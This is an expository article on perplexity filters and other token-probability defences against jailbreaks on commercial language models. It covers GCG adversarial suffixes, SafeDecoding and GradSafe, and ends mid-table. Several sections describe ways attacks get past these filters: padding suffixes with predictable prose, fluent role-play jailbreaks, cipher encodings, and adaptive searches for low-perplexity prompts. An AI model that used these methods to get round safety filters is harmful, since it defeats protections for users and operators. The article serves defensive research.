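# Perplexity Filters and Other Token-Probability Defences on Black-Box Commercial Language Models

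## What are token probabilities, perplexity and black-box models?

A perplexity filter is a defence for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It uses a language model to compute how improbable an incoming message is, and blocks the message if the result passes a threshold. It is particularly suited to attacks that add a string of near-random text to a request the chatbot would otherwise refuse. Several other defences also use the probabilities a language model assigns to text. Anyone who runs a model on their own hardware can see these probabilities. Companies that sell access to a model over the internet, through an application programming interface (API), withhold most of them, and researchers have often concluded that such defences cannot protect commercial models such as OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, a common test case in research from 2023 and 2024.

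### From logits to probabilities

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From any run of tokens it computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary as a candidate to come next. Logits can be negative, and they add up to nothing in particular. A function known as the softmax turns them into probabilities. It raises the number e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results:

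p_i = exp(u_i) / Σ_j exp(u_j)

Here u_i is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, use a four-word vocabulary to show how logits become probabilities. After "So long and thanks for", their example model gives "all" a logit of 1.2, "the" 0.9, "your" 0.1 and "that" −0.5. The exponentials of these logits are roughly 3.3, 2.5, 1.1 and 0.6. Dividing each by their sum, about 7.5, gives probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

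Software usually works with the logarithm of the probability, the logprob, because a product of many small probabilities soon becomes too small for a computer to store, while a sum of their logarithms does not. A token with probability 1 has a logprob of 0, and less probable tokens have more negative logprobs; "all" in the example has about −0.81. Logprobs are enough to calculate perplexity, although papers on defences often state that a method needs "logits". A token's logprob is its logit minus a constant that is the same for every candidate at that position.

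Real vocabularies are much larger. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 50,257 tokens. In *Logits and Perplexity in Causal Language Models*, a Calvin University course notebook, students give GPT-2 the phrase "This weekend I plan to". The most likely next tokens are "go", at 5.8 per cent, and "take", at 5.3 per cent. After "To be or not to", the model gives "be" a probability of 96 per cent.

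"This weekend I plan to" is five tokens long, and GPT-2 returns five lists of 50,257 logits for it, one list per position. The list at each position scores the candidates for the position after it. Only the last list concerns the token to come. The four earlier ones concern tokens that are already in the prompt, so anyone who wants to know how probable the model finds the word "plan" in this phrase looks it up in the list at "I". One pass over a prompt therefore yields a probability for each of its tokens as well as for the next one. (The very first token has nothing before it. Some models place a special start marker in front of the text, and the Calvin notebook simply begins with the second token.)

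This is a by-product of training. As Jurafsky and Martin describe it, training compares the model's probabilities at every position with the token that actually follows, and adjusts the model to make that token more probable.

To write an answer, the model picks a token from its last set of probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. An exchange with a chatbot therefore produces prompt probabilities, for the tokens the user sent, and output probabilities, for the tokens the model generated and their most likely alternatives. A filter that inspects incoming messages needs prompt probabilities, which an API that returns only output probabilities does not directly supply.

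### Perplexity

Perplexity condenses the probabilities of a whole text into one number. For a text x of n tokens,

PPL(x) = exp( −(1/n) Σ log p(x_i | x_1 … x_(i−1)) )

The expression inside the sum is the logprob of each token given all the tokens before it. The formula averages these logprobs, flips the sign and undoes the logarithm.

Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The logprobs are about −0.69, −1.39, −2.08 and −1.39. Their average is about −1.39, so the perplexity is exp(1.39), or about 4. The same result follows without logarithms, because the four probabilities multiply to 1/256, the probability of the whole text, and the fourth root of 256 is 4.

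A perplexity of 4 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. A fair coin has perplexity 2 and a fair die has perplexity 6, to use the examples in the Calvin University notebook. A text the model could predict with certainty would have perplexity 1. Improbable tokens raise perplexity quickly. If the last token of the example had a probability of 1/1024 instead of 1/4, the perplexity of the text would rise from 4 to 16.

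Dividing by n corrects for length, because each extra token makes the whole text less probable. Without this division, a long, ordinary letter would score worse than a short burst of nonsense. Some researchers leave out the final exponential and report the logarithm of perplexity. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023), an early test of the filter against jailbreaks, sets its threshold on this logarithm. A filter blocks the same prompts with either measure, as long as the threshold is on the same scale.

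A text's perplexity depends on the model used to calculate it. Jurafsky and Martin warn that perplexities from two models are difficult to compare when the models split text into tokens differently, so a threshold that works with one model may need resetting for another. The protected model is the one that the defence is meant to keep from giving harmful answers, and the scoring model is the one whose probabilities go into the formula. Jain and colleagues describe their filter as using self-perplexity, which means that a single model plays both roles, but the formula does not require this.

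### Jailbreaks and adversarial suffixes

Developers train commercial chat models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help building a weapon. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the harmful answer anyway. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) defines jailbreaking as a search for a sequence of tokens that makes a target model give an answer that fulfils a harmful goal, as decided by a judge. The definition doesn't restrict the sequence's length or appearance.

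Many jailbreaks are ordinary prose. Some are role-play scripts that people wrote by hand and shared online. Others come from a second language model that drafts a prompt and revises it based on the reply. In an adversarial suffix attack, the attacker instead leaves the harmful request unchanged and appends a string found by an automated search.

The standard case is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou, Wang and colleagues introduced in July 2023 in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. GCG searches for a suffix that makes the model open its answer with agreement, such as "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request. Zou and colleagues reasoned that a model that begins this way will probably go on to give the harmful answer. The search tries to reduce the negative logprob of that opening, given the request and the suffix.

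The search starts with a placeholder suffix and improves it in rounds. In each round, it uses the model's gradients, which estimate how changing a token would affect the outcome, to list promising replacements for each position. It then tries a random batch of single-token swaps from these lists and keeps the best one. The version that Jain and colleagues used has a 20-token suffix and runs for 500 rounds, which requires 513,000 model evaluations across two models.

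Computing gradients requires the model's weights, the numbers set by training. Zou and colleagues therefore ran the search on open models, mainly Vicuna, where it elicited 99 of 100 harmful behaviours. They then sent the suffixes to commercial models whose weights they did not have. The reported success rates reached 84 per cent on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 66 per cent on Google's PaLM-2, but only 2.1 per cent on Anthropic's Claude. Chao and colleagues later measured lower rates, 47 per cent on GPT-3.5 and 4 per cent on GPT-4, and attributed GCG's weaker results mainly to harder test requests and a stricter judge. These models are now several generations old, so the figures are better evidence that suffixes can transfer between models than of how often they work today.

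GCG suffixes look like gibberish, with fragments of words, stray punctuation and scraps of code in no grammatical order. This is because the search optimises only the probability of the agreeable opening, not grammar or sense. Each of the 20 positions has tens of thousands of candidates, and only a tiny share of the possible strings read as language, so the search will almost always end on one that doesn't.

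Attackers also had little reason to make the suffix readable. An attack on an image classifier usually has to look harmless to people, but Jain and colleagues observe that nobody checks the messages that go into a language model. Each token in an unreadable suffix is hard to predict from the one before, so perplexity is very high. In *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe later attacks that try to remove this weakness by searching for suffixes that are both readable and effective.

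### Who can see the probabilities

Security researchers classify access to a system by how much of its interior a person can inspect. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) defines these levels of access for language models. White-box access is full access to the model, including its weights, gradients and activations (the intermediate values inside the network), and the ability to train it further. Black-box access allows a person only to send inputs and study the outputs. Grey-box access is anything in between, such as access to the probabilities from which a model samples its tokens. By these definitions, an API that returns only text gives black-box access, and one that also returns output probabilities gives a limited form of grey-box access.

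Writers use these labels more loosely than the definitions suggest. Yi and colleagues classify attacks that use logits as "white-box", although they note that such an attacker may see little else. Chao and colleagues list "logprob access" as a separate category on their leaderboard. Jain and colleagues use "grey-box" for an attacker who cannot see the model's parameters or key parts of the defence. Many writers call any commercial model a black box, whatever its API returns. Readers therefore cannot tell from the label alone which probabilities are available.

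Access also differs among the parties involved in a commercial model, of which there are at least three. The provider, such as OpenAI or Google, runs the model and has white-box access to it. The deployer, for example a shop with a customer-service assistant, builds an application on the provider's API and receives whatever the API returns. The attacker types into that application or buys API access like any other customer.

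Security research tends to treat access as a limit on the attacker. For example, the 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST, the US standards agency, classifies them partly by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. But an API that hides probabilities from attackers also hides them from deployers, who may want them for defence. The provider can still use them. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a study of Google's own models, notes that a properly implemented perplexity filter might add no computation to normal service, because the model computes perplexity anyway. A shop that rents the same model cannot see those values unless the provider returns them.

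This reasoning implies that a deployer could not run a perplexity filter in front of GPT-3.5-turbo, but published studies disagree on this. In *A Comprehensive Study of Jailbreak Attack versus Defense for Large Language Models*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran the filter on two open models but not on GPT-3.5-turbo, saying that it needs logits and is "incompatible with black-box models". *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) used a perplexity filter only on the open model Llama-3-8B, for much the same reason. Chao and colleagues, however, report attack success rates for a perplexity filter on GPT-3.5-Turbo-1106, the same version that Xu and colleagues tested.

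## How does a perplexity filter work, and which attacks does it stop?

A perplexity filter checks each user message before it reaches the protected model. It runs the message once through a scoring model and compares the resulting perplexity with a threshold the operator has chosen. A message below the threshold goes on to the protected model.

The simplest filter blocks any message above the threshold and returns a refusal. A milder design passes the message on for further checks, for example by a second model that looks for harmful content.

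The filter measures only how predictable a text is, and harmful requests are often quite predictable. Jain and colleagues used a test prompt that begins "Outline a plan to hack into a secure network". This is ordinary English, so a working filter lets it through, and the protected model has to refuse it. The filter is meant to remove the strange strings that stop the model from refusing.

This explains why Jain and colleagues could use harmful prompts to set their threshold. They took AdvBench, the collection of harmful requests that Zou and colleagues published with GCG, and scored every request without a suffix. The highest score became the threshold, so all the plain requests pass. *DecipherGuard* (2025), a study of safeguards for software built on language models, instead uses safe prompts and sets the threshold so that the filter wrongly flags at most a fixed share of them, such as 1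 per cent. An operator who follows this rule knows roughly how many harmless messages the filter will stop, provided that real traffic resembles the safe prompts, whereas an operator who calibrates on AdvBench has to measure this afterwards.

### Whole prompts and windows

The four-token text in the previous section, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, had a perplexity of 4. Suppose an attacker appends four suffix tokens, and the model gives each a probability of 2^−14, about 1 in 16,000. The eight probabilities multiply to 2^−64. The eighth root of 2^64 is 2^8, so the perplexity of the whole prompt is 256.

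That is a steep rise, but the suffix alone would score even higher, because the formula averages it with the ordinary words in front of it. A longer request lowers the average further. If the request had 40 tokens with the same average logprob, the same suffix would raise the whole prompt's perplexity to only about 8.5, which is hard to tell from normal writing.

A windowed filter computes the perplexity of each stretch of the prompt separately and triggers if any stretch exceeds the threshold. It can average the same logprobs over shorter stretches, so it needs no extra pass through the model. In the example, a four-token window over the suffix gives a perplexity of 2^14, or 16,384, regardless of the request's length.

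The position of the windows matters. Jain and colleagues describe breaking the text into contiguous chunks. A chunk that holds the last two tokens of the request and the first two of the suffix would score only about 304 in the example. Overlapping windows that move one token at a time avoid this, because one of them will contain only the suffix.

Short windows raise more false alarms, while long ones dilute short suffixes. A harmless four-token part number fills a four-token window but has little effect on a window of twenty. Long harmless prompts are also more likely to cross the threshold because they contain more windows. Jain and colleagues compared windows of 2 to 20 tokens against suffixes of 5, 10 and 20 tokens, and found that a window of 10 worked best on average.

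### The 2023 experiment

Jain and colleagues tested both versions of the filter on five open chat models with six or seven billion parameters each. Each model scored the prompts meant for it, a method called self-perplexity. The attack prompts were AdvBench requests followed by 20-token GCG suffixes optimised on Vicuna and Guanaco together. The harmless prompts came from AlpacaEval, a set of everyday instructions for testing chat models. The windowed filter used 10-token windows, and its threshold was the highest score of any window in AdvBench.

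| Model | Attack success with no filter | Attack prompts passing, whole-prompt filter | Attack prompts passing, windowed filter | Harmless prompts passing, whole-prompt filter | Harmless prompts passing, windowed filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 79% | 0% | 0% | 88.9% | 85.2% |
| Falcon-7B-Instruct | 70% | 0% | 0% | 97.3% | 96.2% |
| Guanaco-7B | 96% | 0% | 0% | 94.3% | 83.9% |
| ChatGLM-6B | 4% | 1% | 0% | 95.7% | 97.5% |
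| MPT-7B-Chat | 12% | 0% | 0% | 92.4% | 92.9% |
| Average | | | | 93.7% | 91.1% |

Almost no attack prompt passed either filter. This matters most for Vicuna, Falcon and Guanaco, where the suffixes usually worked when there was no filter. Most of the suffixes failed on ChatGLM and MPT even without one.

The test prompts suited the whole-prompt filter because AdvBench requests are typically a single sentence. A 20-token suffix makes up a large part of such a short prompt, so the request does little to dilute the suffix's effect on average perplexity. The experiment does not show whether the filter would catch the same suffix at the end of a two-page document.

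The filters were less accurate on harmless prompts. On average, the whole-prompt filter flagged 6.3 per cent of them and the windowed filter 8.9 per cent. The windowed filter flagged many more than the whole-prompt filter on Guanaco but slightly fewer on ChatGLM and MPT. This can happen because each filter has its own threshold.

The choice of threshold probably contributed to these false alarms. It came from AdvBench requests, most of which are short commands in plain English. AlpacaEval instructions are more varied, so some will exceed it.

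### A million prompts

A false positive rate of 6.3 per cent is a bigger problem when attacks are rare, and on most services they are likely to be very rare.

If a service receives a million prompts and 0.1 per cent are attacks, it receives 1,000 attacks and 999,000 harmless prompts. Even if the filter catches every attack, it also flags 6.3 per cent of the harmless prompts, or about 62,900. Of the roughly 63,900 flagged prompts, about one in 64 is an attack.

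With the windowed filter's false positive rate of 8.9 per cent, about one flagged prompt in 90 would be an attack. A threshold that flagged 1 per cent of harmless prompts would raise this to one in 11. For half of flagged prompts to be attacks, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1 per cent, the same as the share of prompts that are attacks.

The false-alarm rate also depends heavily on the scoring model. The filter flagged 2.7 per cent of the harmless prompts with Falcon and 11.1 per cent with Vicuna. In the example, those rates would produce about 27,000 and 110,000 false alarms.

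Jain and colleagues concluded that rejecting so many ordinary requests "would be untenable". They thought it more promising to use the filter to decide which prompts need further treatment, such as paraphrasing, or to help moderators find malicious users. In the example, a slow and expensive second check would then read about 64,000 prompts instead of a million, but it would never see an attack that the filter missed.

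### Why harmless prompts score high

Perplexity is high wherever the next token is hard to guess, and people have many innocent reasons to write such text.

Code is only partly predictable. Its keywords and brackets follow strict rules, so a model that has seen a lot of code predicts them well. Variable names, file paths and version numbers are harder to predict, and access keys and hashes are harder still because computers generate them to be hard to guess. A programmer who pastes an error log into a chatbot may include several of these, and a windowed filter can flag the prompt because of just one.

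Numbers in mathematics exercises can also raise perplexity, because whoever writes the exercise can choose them freely. If a three-digit number forms one token and all 900 possibilities are equally likely, the best prediction gives the right number a probability of 1/900. That token then has a perplexity of 900, however simple the exercise is.

A model trained mostly on English has difficulty with text in other languages. The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, complicates this further because it gives a single token to strings that were frequent in its training data and builds everything else from shorter pieces. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) gives the example of a three-character Chinese greeting that GPT-2's tokenizer splits into six tokens.

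More tokens do not always mean a higher perplexity, though. In *SoK*, a comparison of jailbreak safeguards, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) sent 315 harmful requests in Bengali through a perplexity filter that scored them with Llama-2-7B, and all of them passed. A likely explanation is that when a tokenizer splits one letter into several tokens, the later tokens are easy to predict from the earlier ones, which lowers the text's perplexity. An operator with users in many languages would therefore have to test the filter in each language.

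Short prompts score high partly because perplexity averages over tokens, so one rare token raises the score more when there are few others. A four-token prompt with three tokens at a probability of 1/4 and one at 2^−14 has a perplexity of 32. A 40-token prompt with 39 tokens at 1/4 and the same rare token has a perplexity of about 5. The first words of a prompt are also hard to predict because little or nothing comes before them, and they make up most of a short prompt. If a user types only a surname and a town, for example, the model has almost no context for predicting either.

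### Attackers who know about the filter

The search that produced the suffixes in the 2023 table did not account for the filter. Jain and colleagues tested an adaptive attack, which takes the filter into account, and assumed the attacker knew everything about the filter and the model. They changed the objective of the GCG search to reward low perplexity as well as an answer that opens by agreeing to the request, with an adjustable weight between the two.

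As the weight on low perplexity increased, the attack success rate fell, eventually below the rate for harmful requests with no suffix. At the highest weight before the attack became ineffective, almost all prompts passed the whole-prompt filter, but only about 20 per cent passed the windowed one.

Shorter suffixes helped the attacker. Ten-token suffixes jailbroke the model 52 per cent of the time and passed the windowed filter 32 per cent of the time, compared with 32 and 17 per cent for 20-token suffixes. These are separate rates, so at most 32 per cent of the ten-token suffixes could have done both.

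Jain and colleagues found this surprisingly good for the defender, because attackers who know about a detector have usually defeated it in research on image classifiers. An attacker can adjust an image's continuous pixel values in tiny steps but can change text only by swapping whole tokens, which makes it harder to build an attack that both works and evades the detector. They cautioned that better search methods for text might remove this advantage.

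*Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan, 2024) shows that an attacker can get past a perplexity filter without a better search for suffixes. The attack leaves the suffix as improbable as before and surrounds it with more probable text, which lowers the prompt's average perplexity.

The experiment replaced the usual ban on harmful content with an unambiguous rule that the model must never write "purple". The researchers generated 3,552 questions that invite the word and trained three open seven-billion-parameter models to avoid it. The trained models obeyed on every ordinary test question. GCG suffixes made the training almost completely ineffective, but adding a perplexity filter restored the defence to 100 per cent on all three models.

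Kim and colleagues next added a passage of simple, predictable prose to the attack prompts. The defence success rate, the share of prompts on which the system avoided the word, fell from 100 per cent to 0 on one model, 6.7 per cent on Vicuna and 24.2 per cent on Llama-2-chat. Almost all the padded attack prompts had lower perplexity than any natural question.

The earlier example shows how this can happen. The eight-token prompt with the suffix had a perplexity of 256. Adding 120 tokens that the model predicts with a probability of 1/2 each lowers the perplexity of the whole prompt to about 2.7. The harmless four-token text had a perplexity of 4 without the suffix, so the attack now looks more ordinary than that text did.

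Kim and colleagues concluded that no classifier based on perplexity or length could stop their attack. Taken literally, this is slightly too strong, because a filter with a minimum as well as a maximum perplexity would catch prompts that score below all natural text. The minimum would help little, though, because an attacker who can push the score that low can also use less padding and keep the score within the normal range.

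The result does not apply to windowed filters. Kim and colleagues attacked a defence that uses the perplexity and length of the whole prompt, a design that Gabriel Alon and Michael Kamfonas built on GPT-2 in 2023. Padding has little effect on a window that contains only the suffix. To pass a windowed filter, the attacker still has to make the suffix more predictable, which Jain and colleagues found difficult with their attack. The windowed version is therefore the stronger defence against suffixes, although it flagged more harmless prompts in the 2023 experiment.

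### Jailbreaks that read like ordinary text

A windowed filter still depends on finding improbable text in the prompt, and jailbreaks written in ordinary prose, such as role-play scripts, contain none. They work through their meaning, which perplexity does not measure.

Yi and colleagues observe that low-perplexity jailbreaks have drawn more attention because so many defences filter out high-perplexity ones. Some attack methods now use perplexity, usually calculated with the target model, to measure how good a prompt is.

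Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested this weakness in *Breaking the Assumptions*. They collected 100 fluent jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources, such as Reddit, GitHub and Discord, and ran them on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. Their perplexity filter used a sliding window of 10 tokens and five thresholds. It flagged none of the 3,000 records, 346 of which were successful jailbreaks.

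The 3,000 records come from the same 100 prompts, repeated across six models and five thresholds, so the sample is smaller than it looks. Even so, the filter detected nothing at any threshold, which is a clear result. Pratap and colleagues add that no other threshold would help, because the attack prompts are at least as predictable as harmless ones, and a limit low enough to catch them would also block most normal traffic. They do not consider this a design flaw. The filter's inventors had already warned that it fails on prompts written by people, and an operator who relies on it against such prompts is using it for the wrong purpose.

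Some attackers disguise a request with a simple cipher or another encoding that the protected model can still read. Zychlinski and Kainan, of the software company JFrog, applied five such encodings to about 20,000 English prompts and measured perplexity with three small models. The encoded prompts look like gibberish to a person, but their scores overlapped too much with those of ordinary prompts for perplexity alone to separate the two clearly.

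Part of the reason may be that some encodings use very few symbols. In a text made only of zeros and ones, the next token has only a handful of possible values, so a model can predict it fairly often without decoding the text. Text that people can't read can therefore still have a modest perplexity. Zychlinski and Kainan obtained a much cleaner separation by counting the average number of characters per token, which requires a tokenizer but no probabilities. Encoded text breaks into many short tokens. In one of their examples, a simple letter-shifting cipher increased the token count of a 613-character passage from 128 to 294.

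### Comparisons with other defences

Two recent studies compared the filter with other safeguards on the same set of attacks. Both used Llama-2-7B as the scoring model, regardless of which model the filter was protecting.

Wang and colleagues tested 13 configurations of safeguards against nine types of attack on Llama-3-8B. Like Jain and colleagues, they set the filter's threshold at the highest perplexity found in a set of harmful requests, but they used the 100 in JailbreakBench instead of those in AdvBench. The filter let through 62 per cent of GCG prompts, compared with at most 1 per cent in Jain and colleagues' 2023 experiment.

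The studies also differ in their models and in how the search produced the suffixes, so the threshold may not explain the whole gap. It is still a plausible cause, because when the threshold is a maximum, one oddly worded request in the reference set raises it for every message that follows. On a set of harmless requests that sound harmful, this filter raised the fewest false alarms of all the safeguards in the ranking, which is also consistent with a high threshold. The rule seems to have given Wang and colleagues a lenient filter, even though it gave Jain and colleagues a strict one.

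A stricter threshold would have caught more GCG prompts but might have done little about the other eight attack types, which passed the filter every time. These included handwritten jailbreaks, prompts written by other models and attacks spread over several messages. Averaged over all nine types, 23.7 per cent of attacks succeeded with no safeguard and 23.9 per cent with the filter. The filter added almost no delay.

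Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, compared 15 defences and also looked at combinations of them. They first measured how much each defence reduced the quality of answers to normal requests, and kept the four input filters that reduced it least. These included the whole-prompt perplexity filter but not the windowed version, which was therefore not tested against attacks.

Those tests ran five attacks on Vicuna and GPT-3.5. Each attack had a fixed number of attempts per harmful request, and the request counted as a success if any attempt worked. The filter nearly stopped the attack that adds a suffix found by automated search, cutting its success rate from 93 to 1 per cent on Vicuna and from 94 to 2 per cent on GPT-3.5. The other four attacks worked about as well as before.

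One of those four also contains a suffix from an automated search, but combines it with a written template. It succeeded on every request, with or without the filter. Dilution would produce this result, although Luo and Han do not examine the cause.

On average, the filter reduced attack success by 19.2 per cent, and nearly all of that reduction came from the one suffix attack. It also lowered the quality score for normal requests by 8.9 per cent. That loss is in line with the false positive rates from 2023, since a harmless question that the filter blocks gets no useful answer. Prompt Guard 2, a text classifier from Meta, reduced attack success by 54 per cent and lowered quality by only 0.8 per cent. It has 86 million parameters, about one eightieth as many as Llama-2-7B.

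The filter was more useful alongside other defences. With Prompt Guard 2 alone, the suffix attack succeeded on 60 per cent of requests on Vicuna and 71 per cent on GPT-3.5. Adding the perplexity filter cut both figures to 1 per cent. It also raised the average reduction in attack success across all five attacks from 54 to 69.6 per cent, but increased the loss of quality from 0.8 to 9.1 per cent. When added to three stronger input filters, it raised the average reduction only from 94.2 to 95.4 per cent. Luo and Han do not include it in any of the combinations they recommend.

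Newer models are also harder to break with the kind of suffix that the filter catches. Without any defence, the suffix attack worked on 94 per cent of requests on GPT-3.5, 13 per cent on GPT-4o and 2 per cent on Claude Sonnet 4. In a separate test with different requests, it worked on 2 per cent on GPT-5.4-mini. Luo and Han generated these suffixes on Vicuna and Llama 2, so the low figures reflect how poorly suffixes from old models transfer to new ones. A suffix optimised on a more recent open model might do better. The perplexity filter did nothing to stop a different attack, which hides the request inside a longer, harmless-looking task. That attack still succeeded on 98 per cent of requests on GPT-4o and 60 per cent on Claude Sonnet 4.

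## What access do defences based on token probabilities need?

Defences based on token probabilities need very different kinds of access. One defence only has to read a single probability for each token the model generates, while another has to change which token the model picks. Researchers often use the phrase "needs logits" for either requirement and write that such a defence therefore cannot protect a model behind an API.

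Some defences use no probabilities. The one in *AlcaTRAz* (Reš, Kaška and colleagues, 2026) edits the prompt without access to weights, gradients, activations or logits. A perplexity filter uses the probabilities of the prompt's tokens. *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses output probabilities to detect backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker plants during training. *SafeDecoding* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) changes the output probabilities before the model picks a token. *GradSafe* (Xie, Fang and colleagues, 2024) uses gradients, and RTV, a detector from *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), uses activations.

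| What the defender needs | Example | How it works | Must it come from the protected model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | AlcaTRAz | Inserts punctuation into the prompt to disrupt a jailbreak | No model access needed |
| Output probabilities of the top tokens | ConfGuard | Flags an answer when more than ten tokens in a row each have a probability above 0.99 | Yes |
| Prompt probabilities | Perplexity filter | Blocks a prompt whose tokens are too improbable on average | No |
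| Full logits and control of decoding | SafeDecoding | Combines the model's next-token probabilities with those of a safer copy | Yes |
| Gradients | GradSafe | Compares a prompt's gradients with those of known harmful prompts | No |
| Activations | RTV | Compares a prompt's activations with a pattern linked to refusals and flags unusual results | Yes, in the published design |

An API that provides one level of access in the table may not provide the next level down. For example, it may return output probabilities but not prompt probabilities.

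Which model must supply the information often matters more to a deployer than how much information a defence needs. GradSafe uses gradients, which require access to a model's weights. Providers of closed models don't release these, but GradSafe can compute the gradients on an open model that the deployer runs. ConfGuard needs much less information, but only the protected model can supply it.

### SafeDecoding

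In a GCG attack on the open model Vicuna-7B, Xu, Jiang and colleagues found that "Sure" was by far the most likely first token of the answer, but that tokens that often begin a refusal, such as "I", "Sorry" and "As", were still near the top of the list. Their defence, SafeDecoding, therefore tries to move one of these into first place.

It needs a second version of the protected model, which the researchers call the expert. They gave the original model 36 harmful requests from 18 categories and used GPT-4 to pick out the refusals. They then fine-tuned a copy on these requests and refusals. Both versions have the same vocabulary, so the defence can compare their probabilities token by token.

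When a prompt arrives, both models compute probabilities for the next token. SafeDecoding takes the k most likely tokens from each and keeps those that appear on both lists, with k just large enough to leave at least five. Each remaining token x gets a new score:

P(x) = p(x) + α (p′(x) − p(x))

Here p is the original model's probability, p′ is the expert's, and α weights the difference between them. SafeDecoding then rescales the scores to add up to 1. An α of 0 gives the original model's probabilities, and an α of 1 gives the expert's. The researchers used 3, which exaggerates the difference between the two models.

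Suppose the original model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.60 and "Sorry" 0.20, while the expert gives them 0.45 and 0.40. "Sure" is more likely than "Sorry" under both models. With α at 3, "Sure" scores 0.60 + 3 × (0.45 − 0.60) = 0.15 and "Sorry" scores 0.20 + 3 × (0.40 − 0.20) = 0.80, so the answer opens with a refusal. On a harmless request, the two models' probabilities should be largely similar, so the scores stay close to the original probabilities.

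SafeDecoding does this only for the first two tokens of the answer, and the original model generates the rest. Changing every token would take longer and could make the model too cautious with ordinary requests. Two tokens can be enough because a model tends to continue as it began, a tendency that GCG also relies on.

The tests used open models from 2023 with about seven billion parameters each. On Vicuna, six kinds of jailbreak succeeded 40 to 100 per cent of the time with no defence and 0 to 9 per cent with SafeDecoding. A perplexity filter in the same test reduced GCG's success rate from 100 per cent to 0 but had no effect on the other five. SafeDecoding added 7 per cent to the time per token on Vicuna and 3 per cent on Llama 2. On MT-Bench, which scores the quality of ordinary answers out of 10, Vicuna's score fell from 6.70 to 6.63 and Llama 2's from 6.38 to 6.07.

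The success rates may be somewhat too low. The researchers searched each answer for stock refusal phrases and counted the attack as a failure if they found one. They report that in 31 of 250 responses the model first refused and then complied, and a phrase search would count such a response as a failed attack. This probably didn't distort the Vicuna results much, because GPT-4 separately rated the harmfulness of Vicuna's answers from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme), and the average for each attack was between 1.08 and 1.44.

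SafeDecoding requires a fine-tuned copy of the protected model, token probabilities from both versions, and a way to make the original continue from tokens the deployer has chosen, so a deployer cannot add it to a closed model using the model's answers alone. At each step it compares the k most likely tokens from each model, increasing k until the two lists share five tokens. It therefore rarely needs all the logits, but there is no fixed limit on how many it needs. The lists probably differ most when one model is about to comply and the other to refuse, which is when the defence matters, so an API that returns only a few top tokens might return too few.

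### Gradients and activations

GradSafe also uses the word "Sure", but only to test the prompt. Xie and colleagues add it after the prompt, as though the model had agreed to the request, and calculate its negative logprob. They then compute the gradient, which estimates how a small change to each of the model's weights would affect this value. In certain parts of the network, harmful prompts produce gradients that are similar to each other and different from those of harmless prompts.

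The researchers located these parts with just two harmful and two harmless prompts. They divided the gradients of Llama-2-7B into about 2.5 million rows and columns and kept those that best separated the two kinds of prompt. A new prompt's score is the average similarity between its gradients and the stored harmful ones, and a score above 0.25 marks it as unsafe.

On ToxicChat, a collection of real user prompts, GradSafe flagged 67 per cent of the unsafe prompts, and about three quarters of the prompts it flagged were unsafe. Llama Guard, a classifier that Meta made by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on about 10,000 examples, was about as precise but flagged only 40 per cent of the unsafe prompts.

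Llama-2-7B did all the detection in these tests, and there was no separate protected model. A deployer could run GradSafe in front of GPT-3.5-turbo, as with Llama Guard, because both need only the text of the prompt and a model on the deployer's own hardware. However, *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) reports that an adaptive attack made GradSafe ineffective by searching for prompts with a low similarity score.

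RTV has a stricter requirement because it uses the protected model's activations. It measures how closely they match a direction associated with refusals, at several layers and token positions, and flags prompts with an unusual combination of results. *Revisiting JBShield* assumes that the defender can read activations at every layer, which only the provider of a closed model can do.

### The 2025 study of stated confidence

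The claim that perplexity filters cannot be used on GPT-3.5 appears, for example, in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, a July 2025 paper by Stephen Obadinma and Xiaodan Zhu of Queen's University. The paper examines attacks meant to lower the confidence that a model states in words, such as the "80%" in "B, 80%". These attacks sometimes change the answer too.

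The defence tests used an attack called ConfidenceTriggers, which adds text to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a deployer places before each user's message. The attack starts with random words related to uncertainty, tries many combinations, keeps those that lower the model's stated confidence most, and recombines them over several rounds. This requires only the model's answers. It produces a string of unconnected words, but a second version of the attack produces fluent sentences, such as advice to "respond conservatively to unfamiliar data".

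Obadinma and Zhu attacked Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5-turbo, using medical, general-knowledge and reasoning questions. The string of words lowered average confidence by 10.3 percentage points on Llama-3-8B and 1.6 on GPT-3.5-turbo. The fluent version lowered it by 3.4 points on Llama-3-8B and 6.7 on GPT-3.5-turbo. They used the fluent version for most of the defence tests because it is harder to filter.

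Three of the defences were filters. The first, a perplexity filter, used the lowest threshold that let through every original prompt. The second was a trained gibberish scanner from LLM-Guard, an open toolkit. The third used GPT-4 to check whether a prompt contained gibberish or tried to influence the model's confidence. The researchers tested each filter on nine combinations of question set and prompting method. The table gives the range of results, with the average in brackets.

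| Filter | Protected model | Attack prompts caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | Llama-3-8B | 0 to 74.5% (25.8%) | 0% |
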